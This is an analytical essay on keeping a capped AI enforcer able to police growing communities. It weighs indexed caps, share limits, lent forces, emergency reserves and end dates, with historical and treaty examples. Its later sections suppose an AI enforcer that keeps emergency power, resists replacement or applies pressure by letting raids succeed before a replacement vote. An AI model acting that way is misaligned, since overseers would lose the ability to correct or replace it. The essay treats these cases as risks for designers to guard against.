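Forethought considers copying the most serious obstacle. Lagging countries can adopt inventions they did not make, as Chinese developers did when they built the AI model DeepSeek-R1 by copying and improving American training techniques. Forethought therefore thinks the leader could outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. Such an effort might be less unusual among self-governing communities, some of which would close their borders to ideas and goods for cultural reasons.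 The right of exit makes secrecy harder, because engineers who leave Upstream take their knowledge with them. Besides protecting the people who leave, enforcing that right may help keep the communities' strengths in balance.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects copying to slow down once AIs do the research, because few people would know anything worth leaking and an AI wouldn't defect to a neighbour. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless they attacked it or cut off its trade.

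A community can also grow by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a rule against invading neighbours doesn't stop a community from taking resources that nobody owns. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could seize much more than 60 percent of the new resources. But even a proportional share could make a temporary lead permanent if the country claimed it when its lead was greatest.

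Forethought estimates that physical capital could double about once a year after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do practically any human job. The yearly doubling in the table is therefore a serious possibility, though it depends on a technology whose economic effects nobody has observed. In the same essay, Forethought considers a company that starts with $1 trillion of machinery and tries to outgrow the rest of the world's $400 trillion. The company would have to double its machinery nine times, or once a month if its monopoly on the best AI lasts another nine months. Forethought would bet against doubling that fast soon after general AI arrives, but later added that rapid advances in AI software made it more plausible.

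### Inventions and mergers

An invention could strengthen a community without warning. If a new weapon makes a community 2.1 times as strong overnight, an enforcer with a 3.2-fold lead can no longer count on beating it. If the enforcer has a tenfold lead, the community would have to become 6.7 times as strong. If the chance of such a jump is 1 percent a year, the chance that it happens within the 38 years in the table is 32 percent.

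Readers debated this possibility when discussing *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that Alexander introduced. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. One reader objected that controls on large data centres would fail if researchers published a learning algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the biggest innovations help large models more than small ones. But this is evidence about the kind of progress seen so far, and the objection was about a different kind.

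Communities can also grow suddenly in a more ordinary way, by merging. Suppose there are 20 equal communities and the enforcer is 3.2 times as strong as each one. If two merge, the enforcer is 1.6 times as strong as the merged community, which is barely enough. If three merge, the ratio falls to 1.07. If five merge, they hold 25 percent of the total strength, and the permitted range closes at 22 percent.

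Communities may merge for innocent reasons, such as a shared religion or a plan to build a dam together. In 1871 the south German states joined Prussia and its allies in a single empire, which gave the rest of Europe a much stronger neighbour. The designers could ban mergers, but that would make communities less self-governing by restricting their choice of government. Even with a ban, communities could form a close alliance, which would have much the same effect as a merger.

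### How attack and defence scale

The formula treats *a*, the lead needed for victory, as a constant. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue that this lead can change as both sides invest more, even if the ratio of their investments stays the same.

In their model of an invasion, the attacker can strike at several points along a border. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker masses its forces at a few points. Each point has room for only a limited force. Their example has ten points, one unit of force fits at each, and the attacker uses up two units to overcome each defending unit.

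With one unit on each side, the attacker sends everything to a point that only a tenth of a unit defends. It loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through. Equal forces of other sizes give these results:

| Units on each side | Attacking units that get through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

As both armies grow, the attacker benefits at first, because it can send more troops through gaps in the defense. Later the defender benefits, because it has enough troops to fill the gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention France's Maginot Line, which left the Belgian border uncovered, probably in part because of cost. If both sides had spent twice as much, the German invasion of 1940 might have been harder.

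This is a problem for an enforcer that has to enter a community to punish it. In the model, an enforcer with five units gets four of them into a community that has one, but none into a community that has five. Doubling the enforcer's force to ten units doesn't help, because only one unit can fit at each point and the defenders there destroy it. A rich enough community could therefore become safe from ground attack no matter how far the enforcer's resource cap was raised.

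But the growth that lets Upstream keep the enforcer out also helps Downstream keep Upstream out. The enforcer would have fewer invasions to punish, but it could no longer free people whom a community has locked in. It would have to rely on other sanctions, such as freezing funds.

Communities may be in the most danger while their borders are between weak and solid. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. A strong defensive advantage is best for both states, because a few weapons are then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily and any war is large. Communities moving from weak borders to solid ones might pass through this stage of moderate attack advantage, which is when they would most need an enforcer.

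Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in attacks on software. If a system has N flaws, and attackers and defenders search independently and find A and D of them, the attackers can expect to find A(N − D)/N flaws that the defenders missed. Suppose the enforcer's software has ten flaws and its maintainers stopped looking after finding and fixing three. Attackers who find three flaws can expect about two to be usable. Once better tools let them find all ten, seven will be usable. If the maintainers had kept looking and fixed all ten, none would be usable. This supports letting outsiders repair a frozen enforcer, although the model leaves out the new flaws that repairs introduce.

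Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern may apply to defence against drone swarms but probably not to missile defence, so communities with large missile forces might remain dangerous however much others spend on protection.

### Growth that nobody sees

So far the enforcer has been able to measure each community's strength, but a community that knows others are watching its growth has a reason to hide it.

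In the *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China agree to restrict AI development, and each plans for the possibility that the other will cheat. According to Alexander, who contributed some writing to the project but isn't one of its authors, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. Most of these chips are in data centres that need the output of entire power plants, and sales records lead to many of the others. *AI 2040* then assumes that a cheating country uses the 1.5 percent that inspectors can't trace to train the most dangerous military AI it can, and calculates that the country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

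*Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post from the project, says that the project's members had different intuitions about secret projects and still have "substantial uncertainty". A reader of that post quotes a narrower estimate from the project's supplement, which gives an 80 percent chance that a competent Chinese effort beginning a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. The 1.5 percent figure is slightly above that range, which suggests that it is a cautious assumption.

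An enforcer between communities should expect less than a decade of warning. In the scenario, lawful AI reaches the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s, so the secret project has to beat opponents that keep improving, which a capped enforcer doesn't. Suppose the enforcer has a fixed 10 percent of the world's chips and Upstream has hidden 1.5 percent. If Upstream's algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the enforcer's don't improve, the enforcer's computing advantage falls from 6.7 times to 1.5 times in about 16 months. A project as small as Upstream's would probably improve its algorithms more slowly unless it could copy other people's, and a lead in computing isn't the same as a lead in strength. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the decade of warning may depend on everyone else continuing to improve.

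The tracing also works because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. In the far future, each community might have its own factory, with no sales records for an inspector to follow. Alexander adds that AI that needs a city-sized data centre today may eventually need only the equipment of a university laboratory. Anyone could then hide a few scattered supercomputers, and neither side could verify such an agreement.

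Hidden growth is especially dangerous because the enforcer discovers it all at once. Suppose Upstream has secret forces a twentieth as strong as its known ones and doubles them every year, while its known forces stay the same. After a little over four years, the secret forces match the known ones. An enforcer that thought it was 3.2 times as strong as Upstream is then only 1.6 times as strong, and a year later about 1.1 times. An inspector who counted only the known forces would have reported no growth during that time.

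### Goertzel's room full of chimps

Someone asked Goertzel how his AI Nanny would recognise a new technology smarter than itself in time to stop it. He answered that the Nanny would be significantly smarter than people, and compared it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising the creative projects of "a room full of chimps".

This is quite a good answer for the first attempt. With worldwide surveillance, the Nanny might well catch the builders while they still had only human abilities, so it wouldn't have to outwit a finished superintelligence.

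The reply assumes that the Nanny still has its lead, but the objection was that somebody might take that lead away. Unlike chimps, people build noticeably better machines each decade, and they increasingly have AI systems to help them. The Nanny, meanwhile, has a strong inhibition against raising its own intelligence quickly. If intelligence were a single number and the Nanny's stayed fixed, rivals who improved by 3.3 percent a year would reduce even a thousandfold lead to a factor of 1.5 over the Nanny's 200-year term.

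Goertzel could reply that the Nanny also has orders to suppress threatening technologies. It would then keep its lead by holding everyone else back for two centuries, and would need to judge correctly every time which research was dangerous. A limited enforcer can't do this because it isn't allowed to supervise research in general. It also supervises near-equals, some of whom may soon be cleverer than it is.

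### The temptation to strike early

An enforcer that expects Upstream to overtake it has a reason to attack while it can still win, which is the logic of preventive war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the losses of war. One of his answers was that a rising state can't commit to not exploiting its greater strength later. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which Patell and Guest cite for the point that a shift in power can cause war even if both sides have complete information.

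Suppose there are two periods, and a period in which Upstream fully obeys the rules is worth 1 to the enforcer. Let p₁ and p₂ be the enforcer's chances of winning a war in the first and second periods, c its loss from fighting a war, and d the weight it gives to the second period. If it strikes in the first period and wins, Upstream obeys in both, so striking then is worth p₁(1 + d) − c.

If the enforcer waits, the best it can get now is full obedience, worth 1. In the second period, Upstream will concede only enough to make a war not worth fighting, which is p₂ − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d(p₂ − c), and the enforcer gains by striking early if

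p₁(1 + d) − c > 1 + d(p₂ − c)

With p₁ = 0.9, d = 0.9 and c = 0.05, striking is worth 1.66. Waiting is worth about 1.05 if the enforcer expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.1, and about 1.68 if it expects a fall to 0.8. The enforcer gains by striking only if it expects its chance to fall below 0.78.

The enforcer would wait if it could count on 73 percent obedience in the second period, and Upstream might gladly promise that to avoid an attack. But both sides know in advance that the enforcer will by then have only a one-in-ten chance of winning a war and can insist on only 5 percent, so the enforcer would not believe the promise.

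Making war more harmful to the enforcer deters an early strike less than one would expect. Raising that harm, c, from 0.05 to 0.5 moves the dividing line only from 0.78 to 0.73, because an enforcer with more to lose from war will also have to accept worse terms later. An early strike can benefit the enforcer unless c exceeds 0.71. An enforcer that cares more about the long run will attack over a smaller expected decline. If it gave the second period a weight of only 0.5, the dividing line would be 0.65. These results require only that the enforcer value obedience to the rules, not that it be selfish or want power.

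The temptation can begin while the enforcer is still much stronger. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, which makes victory less certain than in the earlier examples. The enforcer then has a 0.9 chance of winning when it is nine times as strong as Upstream, and a 0.78 chance when it is 3.6 times as strong. If Upstream's strength doubles every year, the enforcer's chance falls from 0.9 to 0.78 in 16 months.

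Uncertainty about the future may make the enforcer less likely to attack. Patell and Guest point out that countries afraid of American AI can't be sure that AI could make any country dominant, that the United States will get that far, or that it would use its dominance to destroy them. Slightly more reassurance might therefore be enough to prevent an attack.

In the example, however, the enforcer would need a lot of reassurance. If its chance of winning will either stay at 0.9 or collapse to 0.1, it gains by striking as soon as it thinks a collapse is more than about 15 percent likely. If it is certain of the collapse, it has to believe there is at least a 72 percent chance that Upstream will go on obeying by choice in order to hold off. Upstream would find this hard to prove. Patell and Guest note that the people in charge may change, and that the same people may want different things once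 domination becomes possible.

### What happened when power shifted

Thucydides gave the classic account of such a war. He blamed the conflict between Athens and Sparta, which began in 431 BC, on the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. In 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, worried that Russia would finish rearming within two or three years. The German foreign secretary later said that Moltke had urged him that spring to bring about a war soon. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war that broke out in August.

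The political scientist Graham Allison, in *Destined for War* (2017), examined 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war. Critics have questioned both his choice of cases and his explanation of what caused the wars, so 75 percent is not a reliable estimate of the chance of war.

The peaceful cases are at least as useful to an enforcer's designers. Around 1900 the United States overtook Britain, which gave way to American wishes on a border dispute in Venezuela and control of a future canal in Central America. Britain was more worried about Germany and didn't expect the Americans to threaten anything it considered vital. The two-period example assumes that a stronger Upstream will take all it can get away with. If Upstream has little interest in breaking the rules, the enforcer loses much less by waiting.

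While it still had a large nuclear advantage, the United States considered preventive war against the Soviet Union. NSC 68, a government policy paper, rejected the idea in 1950, arguing that a nuclear attack alone probably would not make the Soviet leaders surrender and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The Soviet Union eventually caught up, and the two countries never fought each other directly on a large scale, though they came close and supported opposite sides in many wars.

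An early strike can also make the problem harder to detect. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it could contribute to a nuclear weapon. Iraq then pursued a larger weapons programme in secret, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), argue that such secrecy is central to preventive war. If other states can easily see a state building up its forces, they may be able to stop it by threatening to attack. War becomes more likely when they can't tell what it is doing, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist. An enforcer that can't measure hidden growth could likewise attack a community over growth that never happened.

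### An enforcer that waits

All these governments could choose whether to strike, but a rule-bound enforcer might not have that choice. A closed list of prohibited acts like the earlier specimen doesn't include growth, and the specimen also lets the enforcer disable weapons only while an attack is in progress. If the enforcer treats those rules as limits on its own conduct rather than trying to maximise obedience over time, it has no reason to do the two-period calculation.

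Designers have good reasons to want an enforcer that does not attack a community just because it might overtake the enforcer. Suppose ten communities appear on course to do so, but nine of them would slow down or stay peaceful. An enforcer that struck early would fight nine unnecessary wars to prevent one danger. Permission to attack on a forecast would also be an extreme version of the vague power to "prevent threats to the framework". And a community that trusts the enforcer not to attack it for growing has less reason to hide its growth.

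In the example where the enforcer's chance of winning falls to 0.1, an enforcer that waits loses about 0.6 of a possible 1.9, or nearly a third of the value of full obedience in both periods. In practice, Upstream might lock its gates for good, with nobody able to open them. If Upstream knows beforehand that the enforcer will never strike first, it can also outgrow the enforcer without fear.

Upstream's neighbours may be less patient. They can do the same calculation and have more to lose than the enforcer. If Downstream and ten other communities attack Upstream to stop its growth, they are breaking the rule against invasion, and the enforcer has to defend Upstream. It would then use its last years of superiority to protect the community that is about to escape its control. If it refused to defend Upstream, every community would learn that the ban on invasion doesn't protect anyone who becomes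 too successful.

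## Ways to let the limits move

A capped enforcer has this problem because its limits stay fixed while the communities grow. Designers could write rules that raise the enforcer's limits, restrict the communities' growth, or replace the enforcer before it falls behind.

One case can test all of these rules. As before, there are 20 communities with a strength of 1 each, the enforcer has a strength of 3.2, and the winning margin is 1.5. Communities with half the total strength would join against a rogue enforcer. Over three years, Upstream's share of the communities' total strength rises from 5 to 25 percent, while each neighbour's strength stays the same. Upstream has to grow by about 85 percent a year to do this. That is extremely fast, but the *AI 2040* scenario has American output growing at a similar rate from 2033, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*. The reviewer thinks growth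 of 30 to 60 percent a year is more likely.

| Month | Upstream's strength | Its share | Minimum for the enforcer | Maximum for the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 9% | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| 24 | 3.4 | 15% | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| 36 | 6.3 | 25% | 9.5 | 8.4 |

If nobody acts, the enforcer can count on beating Upstream for only about 15 months. After 33 months, Upstream passes 22 percent and the permitted range closes.

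### Tying the enforcer to the strongest community

The simplest rule sets the enforcer's cap at a fixed multiple of the strongest community's strength. Inspectors measure every community each month, and the cap adjusts automatically, without a vote. This keeps the enforcer's lead from shrinking, which removes its main reason to attack early.

Suppose the multiple is 3.2, the enforcer's lead at the start. As Upstream grows, the enforcer's cap passes the maximum in the table soon after month 15, about when a frozen enforcer would have become too weak. By month 36 the enforcer has a strength of 20, and overruling it would take 30. All the communities together, including Upstream, have only 25, so they can no longer overrule it, even though nobody has broken a rule.

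A multiple of 1.5 delays this until month 33, but it leaves the enforcer too weak if an inspector slightly underestimates Upstream. The designers could also add a second ceiling on the enforcer, set at a third of the communities' combined strength. In the example, this preserves the check permanently, but the enforcer can't deter Upstream once Upstream passes 22 percent of that combined strength.

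Britain tied the size of its navy to the size of its rivals' navies in a similar way. From 1889 its policy was to have at least as many battleships as the next two naval powers combined. When Germany began to build a large fleet around 1900, Britain built more ships, and German admirals cited these to argue for more of their own. By 1912 Britain had given up the old standard and was aiming to have 60 percent more of the newest battleships than Germany. The rule wasn't the only cause of the rivalry, but it committed Britain to building more ships whenever its rivals did.

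An indexed cap also rewards capture. If Upstream secretly controls the enforcer, each unit of strength Upstream adds for itself brings another 3.2 units under its command. The enforcer also gains from any overestimate of Upstream's strength, because that raises its own allowance, so somebody else should do the measuring. If Upstream later shrinks, the enforcer has to hand machines back. It can't hand back a better understanding of strategy, so designers would be wise to index only its resources.

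### Capping the communities

The alternative is to limit the communities, for example by forbidding any of them to hold more than a set share of the total strength. Inspectors again supply the figures, and a community that exceeds its share has to stop growing, disarm or split up. In the earlier model, the largest workable share is 22 percent, but at that share only one strength is permissible for the enforcer. For the enforcer to keep a twofold lead, no community may hold more than 17 percent, and for a 3.2-fold lead the limit is 10 percent.

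With the limit at 17 percent, Upstream has to slow down after 26 months. It is still allowed to grow as fast as the communities together, so it has a reason to share its inventions with its neighbours. But it will probably obey only if the enforcer can make it. An enforcer still at a strength of 3.2 could not, because Upstream is at 3.8 by then. The share cap therefore works only if the enforcer has kept pace, and it is also needed to stop an indexed enforcer from growing too strong.

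This is a heavy restriction in a world built to let people live as they like. Upstream may have grown because it is well run and people want to move there. If the cap counts people, Upstream has to turn them away, and the right to leave a bad community is less useful when the good ones are full. A community can also exceed its limit because of misfortune elsewhere. If a disaster halved the strength of the other 19, a community with 15 percent of the total would have 26 percent.

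Designers could reduce these drawbacks by having the cap count only things that can quickly be used for force, such as weapons, robots and AI chips. The cap would still favor some ways of life over others, because a commercial town would give up much of what it values while a religious settlement that wants no robots would give up nothing.

### Two plans to limit AI development

Two recent proposals would cap countries in roughly this way, though for a different purpose. Both try to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

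The first, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is the AI Futures Project's recommended course for the United States and China. In the project's scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the plan sets a ceiling on AI ability, which both countries raise together, at the same rate, until they pause in the mid-2030s. The plan also limits production, according to passages quoted in the review. Countries may at most quadruple their output of robots and computing power each year. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, a widely used AI chip. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000 that year.

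These limits would not have stopped Upstream. It grows by 85 percent a year, which is well within a fourfold limit on production and even within the limit of one doubling a year that Rodriguez and Cox give for economic growth in the plan. A limit on growth rates keeps the relative sizes of communities stable only if they all grow at about the same rate, so an enforcer between communities needs a limit on shares.

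Plan A would also keep countries level by making AI companies publish their methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios (*First look*) that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights". Each country could also inspect the other's data centres. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop, according to *Introducing Plan A*. Robots and AI-run factories would have to stay in special zones that all parties can watch.

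If one country cheated under Plan A, the other could destroy its computing power. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its new ones in Canada, where the rival could easily attack them. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* adds that each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep working. The cheater would be expected to retaliate.

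Forethought doubts that a country could detect cheating and destroy the data centres within days, but its main worry is that the country would choose not to, because retaliation would destroy its own data centres. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, and with them most of the physical economy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide instead. A separate enforcer would also be more likely to act, since it has no economy of its own to lose, but a false alarm would be disastrous.

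The plan also lets computing power accumulate while it holds back software. Forethought estimates that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed then, runaway AI improvement could be about 600 times faster than it would have been without the build-up. A cap on communities should therefore limit what they own as well as what they do with it, or a community that abandons the rules could become much stronger almost at once.

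The second proposal is stricter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that limits how many calculations a country may use to train an AI:

- Training with more than 10²⁴ calculations is illegal, and so is further training of an existing model with more than 10²³.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, training needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
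- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a registered and monitored facility.

The last rule supports the others because an unregistered group of chips within its limit is of little use for forbidden training. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to do 10²² calculations but two years to do 10²⁴.

A government accused of cheating would have five days to respond, according to MIRI's *Summary*. If the charge is true, the government may face extra monitoring, the loss of hardware or sanctions. As a last resort, other countries may use cyberattacks or military force against the facilities involved.

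In the version published in 2026, Scher and colleagues explain that the treaty also restricts research because, if algorithms became three times as efficient every year, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also acknowledge that governments could misuse the monitoring, but think racing to build superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny.

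*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, raises the same worry about surveillance. It argues that if most of the economy runs on AI, a government that can inspect AI computing can inspect nearly everything. It also objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding which uses to ban, beyond two presidents bargaining and threatening each other. A reply from the AI Futures Project side says that the plan would still be better than the present situation and that suggestions for a better procedure are welcome.

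Scher and colleagues do have a procedure, but it gives every member of the governing council a veto. With a veto, Upstream could block any attempt to lower its limit, so the communities would have to agree on the formula before anyone knew which of them would outgrow the rest. Agreement may be difficult even at the start. The reviewer of Plan A expects the plan's robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate, because a limit per person would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on existing numbers.

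A short list of capped weapons and machines seems tolerable in exchange for peace between communities. Capping research is much harder to accept, because inspectors would have to know what people were thinking about as well as what they owned.

### Lending forces to a small enforcer

The communities could instead keep the enforcer at 3.2 and lend it machines when it needs them. The enforcer or a threatened community asks for help, and each of the other communities decides whether to send it. By month 36, deterring Upstream takes 9.5, so the enforcer has to borrow 6.3, about a third of what the other 19 communities have.

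Lending machines to an enforcer is the safest way to strengthen it, if the lenders can recall them at any moment. An enforcer that misbehaved would fall back to 3.2, and a coalition with 4.8 could beat it. If it could keep the machines, it would have 9.5 and the lenders would have 12.7, less than the 14.3 they would need to beat it. Each lender should therefore keep the power to switch off its own machines.

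But each community would rather have the others do the lending. Suppose a lender loses 1 by making a loan, deterring Upstream is worth 5 to each of the 19, and each loan raises the chance of success by one nineteenth. A lender then loses 1 for a benefit to itself of about 0.26. Every community refuses, although if all of them lent, they would together lose 19 and gain 95. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described this problem in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), and found that larger NATO members spent a bigger share of their income on defence than smaller ones.

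Conditional pledges would help. If no loan takes effect until, say, 15 communities have promised one, no community has to fear being the only lender. But communities also have to keep their promises, and countries have often broken theirs.

The United Nations was supposed to rely on forces lent by its members. Article 43 of its Charter calls for agreements to put these forces at the Security Council's disposal, but no country has ever concluded one. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the UN requested troops from 19 governments that had promised to keep some ready, and none agreed to send them.

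Lenders may also have other business with the aggressor. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations imposed sanctions but left out oil, partly because Britain and France wanted Italy's support against Germany. Italy won the war in seven months.

Collective action succeeded after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. A large coalition drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February 1991, but it took more than five months to assemble and attack, and the United States supplied most of the troops. A community with a strong interest in the outcome, like Downstream, may have to supply most of the force, but none of Upstream's neighbours is strong enough to do so alone.

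A loan that arrives after five months could still recover a reservoir. It wouldn't help against a plague, and it may not deter Upstream from seizing the reservoir. On the earlier figures, Upstream would be deterred only if it thought its neighbours were more likely than not to send their machines, and the record of collective security would give it reason to doubt that.

### Emergency powers

To avoid the delay, the communities could keep machines as well as supplies in an emergency reserve. A vote or a set number of keyholders would unlock the reserve, and it would lock again after a fixed time. The upstream community might then hold back without anyone unlocking the reserve.

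The Roman Republic had an office like this, the dictatorship. In a crisis, a consul, normally on the senate's advice, named a dictator, who had to step down when he finished his task or after six months, whichever came first. The Romans used the office roughly eighty times between about 500 and 202 BC, sometimes only to hold elections or perform a ritual. Ancient writers report no dictator in that period who used it to make himself ruler, though the early part of their record includes legends.

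The office then fell out of use for 120 years. Sulla revived it in 82 BC, after taking Rome with an army loyal to him. He received it without a time limit but eventually resigned. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC. The six-month rule had worked while dictators commanded citizens who expected to go home, but it couldn't restrain a general whose soldiers would fight for him against the state.

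Modern emergency powers have a worse record. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The crises themselves may explain some of that difference. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that about nine in ten constitutions provide for emergencies, and that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the government more advantages in an emergency. They had not expected the second finding, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power.

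Neither study reports what share of emergencies end in abuse, but examples that lasted too long are easy to find. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times. By the time it ended two years later, parliament had made several of its powers permanent.

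The holder of emergency powers therefore shouldn't decide whether to renew them. In the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body may change the limits on training at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it, and any member can refuse. The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that each extension should need a bigger majority, rising from 60 to 70 and then 80 percent. With 20 communities, that means 12, 14 and 16 votes.

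Upstream's growth doesn't fit this pattern, because it won't be over in six months. By month 36 the enforcer needs its extra 6.3 permanently. If the communities keep renewing the emergency, they have in effect raised the cap, which puts the enforcer above the maximum in the table. If they follow Ackerman's rule, five communities friendly to Upstream can eventually leave the enforcer unable to deter it.

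An AI enforcer also can't be relied on to give up its extra power voluntarily, as the Roman dictator Cincinnatus supposedly did after about two weeks. With a strength of 9.5, it could resist communities that tried to take the machines back, so the machines should stop by themselves when their licences or fuel run out. The store should hold only things that can be locked up again. That excludes self-improvement, because if the communities lifted the cap on it for a month, the enforcer would still have what it learned once the cap was back.

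### End dates and handovers

The last remedy is to end the enforcer's charter on a fixed date, when the communities choose a successor suited to current conditions. Nobody has to prove that anything is wrong before the change, so an end date can deal with goal drift and outdated rules that nobody has noticed. The other remedies do little about these unnoticed problems.

An end date helps less when growth is rapid. With a ten-year term, the enforcer would lose its safe margin over Upstream in the second year. Even yearly terms would not be enough. If the communities chose a new enforcer in month 12 from the middle of the permitted range, with a strength of about 4.4, Upstream would escape it in month 21, three months before the next handover. After month 33, no successor of any strength would be adequate. End dates suit slower growth. At 5 percent a year, an enforcer with a lead of 3.2 would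 outlast a ten-year term.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys arms-control and environmental treaties and finds that none states the conditions under which the whole treaty should end. For an agreement to limit AI, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation sets the conditions for relaxing the limits. The organisation would exist from the start of the period to give it time to work out when further development was safe.

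Finke also warns that people can prepare for a date they know in advance. Upstream could stockpile weapons for the week when the old enforcer leaves and the new one is still learning. Anyone hoping to influence the choice of successor would know when to offer bribes. A condition such as "when a safer system exists" avoids a fixed date, but companies that want to sell the new system will work hard to appear to meet the condition.

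A community might also leave the agreement early. Finke suggests four months' notice, based on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a large AI data centre so far, while the treaty by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months. At its rate in the example, Upstream would grow by 23 percent in four months and 85 percent in twelve. Longer notice helps its neighbours only if Upstream keeps to its limits until the notice period ends.

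The outgoing enforcer and the people who control it have to accept their replacement. The Second Bank of the United States had a 20-year federal charter that expired in 1836. President Jackson vetoed an early renewal and then moved the government's deposits elsewhere. The bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, cut lending sharply, partly to cause enough distress that Congress would have to change course. He failed, but businesses went bankrupt in the meantime. An enforcer that everyone depends on could apply much more pressure by letting a few raids succeed just before the vote on replacing it.

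An enforcer that cares about peace may also resist being replaced because it expects its successor to do worse. Designers could try to give it a goal that covers only its own term. It would then have no reason to stay, but it would also have no reason to leave full stores and working machines behind, so inspectors would have to watch its last months closely.

The handover can be gradual. If the communities switch off a tenth of the old enforcer's machines each month and start the same number under the new one, the combined strength stays at 3.2 throughout. Running two complete enforcers side by side would be riskier, because together they might be too strong to overrule. The old machines should also need a new licence after the end date, so that the old enforcer loses power if the communities do nothing. But if the communities can't agree on a successor in time, they will have no enforcer.

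A handover to a better system might also be the last one. In Plan A, AIs get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons once people are very sure that AIs share their interests, perhaps around 2040. People would still run day-to-day policy. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose, including a record of solving AI safety problems over several years and an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence. These would be sensible tests for a new enforcer too. But if the tests were wrong, the communities couldn't correct a successor stronger than all of them together. Each successor therefore needs its own limits and end date to remain correctable.

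The table compares how the five remedies would work in Upstream's case.

| Remedy | Speed of response | Dependence on detection | Effect on external checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index the enforcer's cap | As fast as it can add machines | High, because hidden growth doesn't raise the cap | Weakens them as Upstream grows, and ends them if the lead is large |
| Cap the communities | Acts before an attack, if the enforcer has kept pace | Very high, because every community needs inspecting | Preserves them |
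| Lend forces | Weeks to months, if the lenders agree | Moderate, because an open attack is easy to see | Strengthens them if lenders can recall their machines |
| Unlock a reserve | Hours to days, if the keyholders agree | High, because emergencies can be faked or missed | Suspends them while the reserve is open |
| Set an end date | Only at the end of the term | Low for the date, high for choosing the successor's strength | Renews them if the old enforcer leaves and the new one is limited |
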